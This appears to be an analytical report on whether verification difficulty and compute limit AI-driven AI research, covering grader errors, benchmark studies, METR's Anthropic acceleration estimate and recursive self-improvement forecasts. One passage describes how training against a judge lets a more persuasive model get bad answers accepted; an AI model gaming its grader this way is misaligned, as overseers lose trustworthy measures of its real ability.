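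How easily work can be checked does not fully explain where OpenAI's agents succeed. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents there completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference software, which runs finished models, even though a developer can test such software by running it and measuring its speed and output. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls this uneven performance a "jagged frontier".

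Companies' training priorities also make the comparison harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, and warned that work which is harder to verify may not have sped up as much. It found no speed-up on a fourth measure, WeirdML, even though a program scores that one too. Epoch AI suggested that companies had not focused their reinforcement learning on tests like this, where models have no outside tools, but it also had little earlier data for comparison. If so, the speed-up matched what companies trained for more closely than it matched how easily answers could be checked.

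### Poor measurement can hide progress or invent it

The evidence for slow progress on open-ended work comes from the same imperfect graders that make it hard to train models for that work. Suppose a grader misjudges a fifth of good answers and a fifth of bad ones. If a model's true success rate rises from 50% to 80%, its measured rate rises only from 50% to 68%. A perfect model would score 80%, and the score would not show any further improvement.

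HealthBench may already have this problem. In the AI Security Institute's tests, a far larger token budget barely raised the models' scores. Longer reasoning may do little for medical advice, or the rubrics may not measure what it adds. Similarly, in OpenAI's original study, doctors could raise the rubric scores of answers by models from 2024, but not of answers by models from April 2025.

Measured success can just as easily rise when the model hasn't improved. Suppose a model's true success rate stays at 50% and the grader accepts all its good answers. If the model becomes more persuasive, and the grader accepts 40% of its bad answers instead of 10%, the measured rate rises from 55% to 70%. Training against a judge encourages this, so a rising rubric score is weaker evidence of progress than a rising count of Lean proofs.

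Checkable tasks have measurement problems too, but people can usually find them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR's older tasks became too easy to tell the best models apart. The time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR responded by adding longer tasks. Harder essay tasks would help less, because they would still need a judge who can recognise a better essay.

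### Does practice on checkable tasks carry over?

If training in mathematics made models better at legal work, a shortage of legal verifiers would matter much less. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of transfer in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They examined more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved in mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics alone, by two methods, and found that transfer depended on the method. Reinforcement learning, which uses a verifier, also made the model better at other kinds of work, while training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at them.

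Transfer also depends on what the base model has already learned. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained models on six subjects with automatic scoring. The models improved readily at mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining text, even when they were trained on other subjects. To improve at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, they mostly needed training on those subjects. Because answers in all six subjects can be checked, the experiment did not test transfer to open-ended work.

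DeepSeek's development of R1 comes closer to a direct test because the company published scores after each stage of training. Two of the benchmarks, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, use a model to judge answers to ordinary, mostly open-ended requests.

| Stage of training | AlpacaEval before and after | ArenaHard before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 50.1 to 55.8 | 77.0 to 73.2 |
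| Final reinforcement learning, with reward models for helpfulness | 62.1 to 87.6 | 75.6 to 92.3 |

Training on mainly checkable reasoning tasks had a mixed effect on open-ended answers. Adding a judge for helpfulness raised both scores a great deal. This suggests that, in 2025 at least, training with an imperfect verifier of open-ended answers improved them more than training with a good verifier of other tasks. But a model judged the answers both in training and in the final evaluation, and such judges tend to favour long, well-formatted answers. Some of the 25-point gain on AlpacaEval may therefore reflect style.

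## When AI does AI research, is computing power still the limit?

AI research falls between work that a program can score and work that people have to judge. After a researcher trains a model on a new mixture of text, a computer can measure the result in minutes. But the training may occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so checking an idea can take far more compute than thinking of it. As AI systems take over the coding and suggest more ideas, waiting for experiments could become the slowest part of the work.

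### Small experiments as verifiers

No company can afford a full-size training run for every idea, so researchers test most ideas on small models first. These small experiments are imperfect verifiers. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many changes look good on small models but not on large ones, according to an Epoch AI analysis of software progress. Other changes work only on large models. For example, training GPT-2 to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time.

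As a hypothetical example of how much compute this takes, suppose one idea in 20 would improve a large model. A small test uses 0.1% of the compute of a full training run, and it passes 80% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, 40 good ones and 95 bad ones pass. If a convincing test of each of these 135 ideas uses a tenth of a full run, the whole process takes as much compute as 14.5 full runs, with the convincing tests accounting for 13.5 of them.

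An AI system that produced ideas ten times as fast would raise the compute needed from 14.5 full runs to 145. A system with better judgement would need less compute for each discovery. If one in ten of its ideas were good, finding the same 40 good ideas would take nine full runs instead of 14.5.

### Improvements that pay off only at scale

Software progress means that better algorithms or data reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI's best guess is that this requirement falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. Taken at face value, this suggests that better algorithms and data have contributed more to AI progress than chips have.

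Epoch AI gives a good reason to be suspicious of a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs are not very different. Better training data probably explains much of the gain, and some may come from a few inventions that become more valuable as training runs grow.

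Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. In training runs of 10^15 operations, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match the transformer. At 3 × 10^16 operations it needed 26 times as much, and if the trend continued to 10^23 it would need more than 20,000 times as much. Most of that gain came from the transformer itself and from the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text. A company that had never enlarged its training runs would have seen little of the gain.

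The study only weakly supports such a large claim, because its experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and the rest is extrapolation. Its result also works out to only 2.23 times a year, which leaves much of the tenfold estimate unexplained. Epoch AI adds that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily. It still leans towards thinking that compute would limit automated research, and gives about a 15% chance that automation would bring a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year.

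### Can faster research make up for a lack of chips?

Economists treat this as a question about substitution. Let L be the amount of research labour, whether by people or AI, and E the compute available for experiments. A common formula for the rate of progress is

Y = (0.55 L^ρ + 0.45 E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input can replace the other. The table shows how much faster progress becomes when labour grows and compute stays the same.

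| Elasticity of substitution | Ten times the labour | A thousand times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 2.0 times | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 3.5 times | 45 times |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.8 times | 318 times |

If the elasticity is 0.5, even unlimited labour could do little more than double the rate of progress, but if it is 2, a company with enough AI researchers would hardly need more chips.

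In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the records of four leading AI companies. Labour and compute were good substitutes in one version of their model but poor ones in another, which allowed for the growing size of frontier models. The second version seems closer to how the work is done, because the experiments needed to settle a question take more compute as models grow. But data from four companies are not enough to decide between the two versions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats experimental compute as a possible but unproven bottleneck.

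The middle row of the table, where progress is proportional to L^0.55 × E^0.45, is a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. It agrees with METR's guess, in a July 2026 note, that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double overall progress.

A similar limit applies to time. If experiments and checking take a share s of a research cycle, and everything else becomes k times as fast, the whole cycle speeds up by

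1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If experiments take 30% of the research cycle and everything else becomes 10 times as fast, the cycle takes 37% as long as before, so research goes 2.7 times as fast. If everything else became instantaneous, research would still go only 3.3 times as fast.

AI researchers run on chips, as their experiments do, so a company whose AI does all the research has to divide its compute between the two. Under Greenblatt's formula, the best split is 55% for the researchers and 45% for the experiments, and doubling the total doubles the rate of progress. More efficient AI researchers would also speed up progress, but more compute would always help. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, current trends point to an AI that designs its own successor if they continue far enough with enough compute, but this outcome is not inevitable.

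### Companies that are short of chips

Chinese AI companies provide something close to a natural experiment in doing AI research with less compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and less compute makes it harder to run experiments.

*The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2026 that Moonshot, another Chinese company, expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. If this forecast is right, compute is Moonshot's binding constraint, since the company would still have its researchers and their ideas. But we would not know whether the delay came from fewer experiments or from slower final training runs.

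The best Chinese models are nevertheless only months behind, which is closer than one might expect from a tenfold difference in spending. This is partly because a follower can run fewer experiments by using methods others have already tested, or by training on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI thinks both helped DeepSeek come close to OpenAI's o1 within months. A company at the frontier has nobody to copy, so it may need more compute for each advance.

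### How much compute does good judgement save?

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the value of choosing experiments well, using eight research tasks in areas such as selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning models. To separate judgement from programming skill, they had the model under test choose the experiments and interpret the results, while a second AI agent, always based on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, for up to 40 hours.

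Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. They then divided the compute the best expert needed to reach a given score by the compute the model needed. This ratio averaged 2.3 for Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so the model would typically have needed about 17 hours to match an expert who used all 40. The average attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert.

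In the research cycle above, being 2.3 times as efficient would cut the time for experiments from 30% of the original cycle to 13%. Research would then go 5 times as fast instead of 2.7, and the maximum speedup would rise from 3.3 times to 7.7. Better judgement can reduce the number of rounds of experiments, which extra chips often cannot do.

This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the models' final results, relative to the experts' results, doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

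The tasks were also easy to check, with scoring usually taking under ten minutes. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the scores from the models. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and the experts had been able to see their scores. But it suggests that a clear measure of success helps the model considerably. Without one, the models mostly built their own tests, and the older model's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

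Even with the scores available, the models were worse than the experts at deciding whether an improvement was real. The best experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation.

None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. Most submissions combined known methods, so the test provides little evidence about which side would be more likely to invent the next transformer.

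Thinking longer before each experiment may save some compute, but the evidence is weak. When the researchers made Opus 5.0 use at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the current experiment finished sooner, its efficiency rose by 38% and its total cost by 53%. The confidence interval for the efficiency gain included zero.

TasteVal gives each model a problem to work on, whereas a research leader has to decide which problems are worthwhile. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. This kind of judgement is the hardest to train because no quick experiment can score a proposal.

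### Is AI already speeding up research at Anthropic?

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

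METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This is important evidence against the view that research can speed up only as fast as training runs grow.

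But outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which would bear most directly on whether compute is a limit.

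Training compute is also only part of the compute a company uses. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments when its researchers become more productive. Counting that compute separately, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. In Greenblatt's formula, for example, doubling both labour and experimental compute doubles progress, but labour accounts for only 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale.

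The two estimates partly answer different questions. If Anthropic buys more chips because AI has improved, AI did cause the acceleration, but the acceleration would have been smaller without the chips. Tadepalli concludes that limiting R&D compute would be an effective form of regulation.

Employees' impressions suggest a larger effect. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, mentions informal staff reports that internal tools had made researchers twelve times as productive. With compute unchanged, that would mean 3.9 times as much progress under Greenblatt's formula, about twice what METR measured. An elasticity of 0.5 would give 2.0, close to METR's estimate. But employees may simply overrate how much AI helps them.

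Greenblatt had already doubted a more modest claim. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were helping as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings.

### Can a company tell whether its AI is really improving?

METR's finding applies to well-specified tasks. A company that automated its research would also need to know whether each new model was better at everything else, which can be hard to judge. Genewein and colleagues call this the "Evaluation Problem". The company can keep the better of two models only if it can tell which is better, and that becomes hard when the models are judged on work that takes years or that nobody at the company could do.

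Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, develops this into an argument that automating AI research won't quickly produce AI that excels in every field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed argues as follows:

1. AI systems become good at what they can practise.
2. For most kinds of work, the internet contains descriptions and advice but few records of people actually doing the work. Training on these is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games.
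3. Learning more efficiently from data does not help when the relevant data does not exist.
4. Simulations cannot supply the missing data, because customers, voters and opponents reveal what they want only by acting.

An AI improving itself inside a data centre would therefore get better scores without becoming much better at most real work. Reed points out that software project maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench. A company that measured progress only by those grades would have overestimated its models.

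One answer is that an automated laboratory might invent a way for AI to learn each new field quickly after it is deployed. Reed replies that nobody could tell which learning method was best without testing the methods on a varied set of real problems. GPT-6 Astra's quick learning on ARC-AGI-3, four months after the essay, weakens this reply, but games with exact rules and immediate feedback are poor evidence about whether AI could quickly learn to win an election.

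Another answer is that AI companies get some of the real-world signal Reed has in mind from their users' requests and corrections, and ChatGPT alone has around a billion users. Reed would accept this, since he expects progress to come through deployment. His argument therefore gives a reason to expect AI to improve at medicine or management only as fast as people use it in those fields. It gives little reason to expect AI research itself to slow down, because the experiments in AI research take place in the data centre.

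### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Recursive self-improvement means that better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. A loop like this can speed up progress without being able to keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it would continue with no growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. In their basic model, the condition is

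a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage change in the rate of software improvement when existing software becomes 1% more efficient. It is below one if good ideas get harder to find. The feedback through AI adds b × c, where c is how much more capable the models become with 1% more efficient software, and b is how much those capabilities speed up research. A shortage of compute for experiments would reduce b, because more capable AI researchers would spend more of their time waiting for results.

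They estimate that the condition holds if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest the gain is about 9%, so the loop is not yet strong enough to meet it, but it has been getting stronger.

The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas moving from 9% to 15% would take an increase of only two-thirds. Naam uses Cunningham and colleagues' model but also draws on data from OpenAI. Because the two estimates rest on similar evidence, such a large difference between them is a good reason to distrust both.

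Naam also argued in September 2026, five weeks before METR published its estimate, that there was no sign of a runaway acceleration. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at released models could still reasonably conclude that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate, but that Anthropic's internal models rule this out. But METR's finding does not refute Naam's main claim, because Anthropic's outside inputs were not held fixed during the acceleration. Naam accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be the next to do so.

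TasteVal supplies a stronger reply by adding research judgement, which Cunningham and colleagues had left out of their calculation. It uses Jaffe and Sherburn's finding that experimental efficiency now doubles with every 4.6 points on the index. If AI ran the whole laboratory, the loop would sustain itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the value of better researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself over only the upper half of that range. If experiments took more than about 30% of spending, it would not sustain itself at all. The result therefore depends on how much of the budget goes to experiments as well as on how well AI chooses them.

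### What the forecasts assume

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their result into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of the automation of AI research published by Daniel Kokotajlo and three colleagues. The dates it forecasts depend heavily on how quickly research judgement improves as AI becomes more capable. Jaffe and Sherburn started from Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings and changed only that rate.

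| | Kokotajlo's settings | TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Index points needed to double research judgement | About 8 | 4.6 |
| Chance that better judgement alone makes progress keep accelerating | 51% | 88% |
| Median date for superintelligence | Mid-2030 | Late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

A single assumption about judgement moves the median by more than a year and a half. The earlier date holds only if results from one chip carry over to experiments on many thousands of chips, and if AI gets better at choosing problems as quickly as at choosing experiments. The TASTE results give some reason to doubt the second assumption. If AI improves more slowly at choosing problems, the median moves back towards 2030 or beyond. Jaffe and Sherburn call these figures naive extrapolations rather than forecasts.

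Patel's forecast depends more on generalisation. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", published in November, he expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and gives the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason. That progress would have to carry over first to AI research, where a check can take weeks of compute, and then to fields such as medicine and politics, where even unlimited compute would not make the results arrive sooner. If it carries over only to AI research, AI could still match the best AI researchers by 2030, but his date for other experts could slip back towards his earlier estimate of the mid-2030s.

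Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the subject on Patel's podcast on 27 November, expects progress to take longer. He gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier work in which Erdil and others found that returns to software research had historically been too low for self-sustaining acceleration without an additional loop through AI. They also cite him on the possibility that a shortage of good data will slow progress.

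Erdil's forecast depends heavily on whether AI labour can overcome such shortages. If new evidence persuaded him that it could, he might raise the chance of an explosion before 2029 from 20% to 60%. His median date for full automation would then move from 2040 to about 2030, assuming automation followed the explosion within a year or two. If he instead ruled out an early explosion, the median would move later than 2040.
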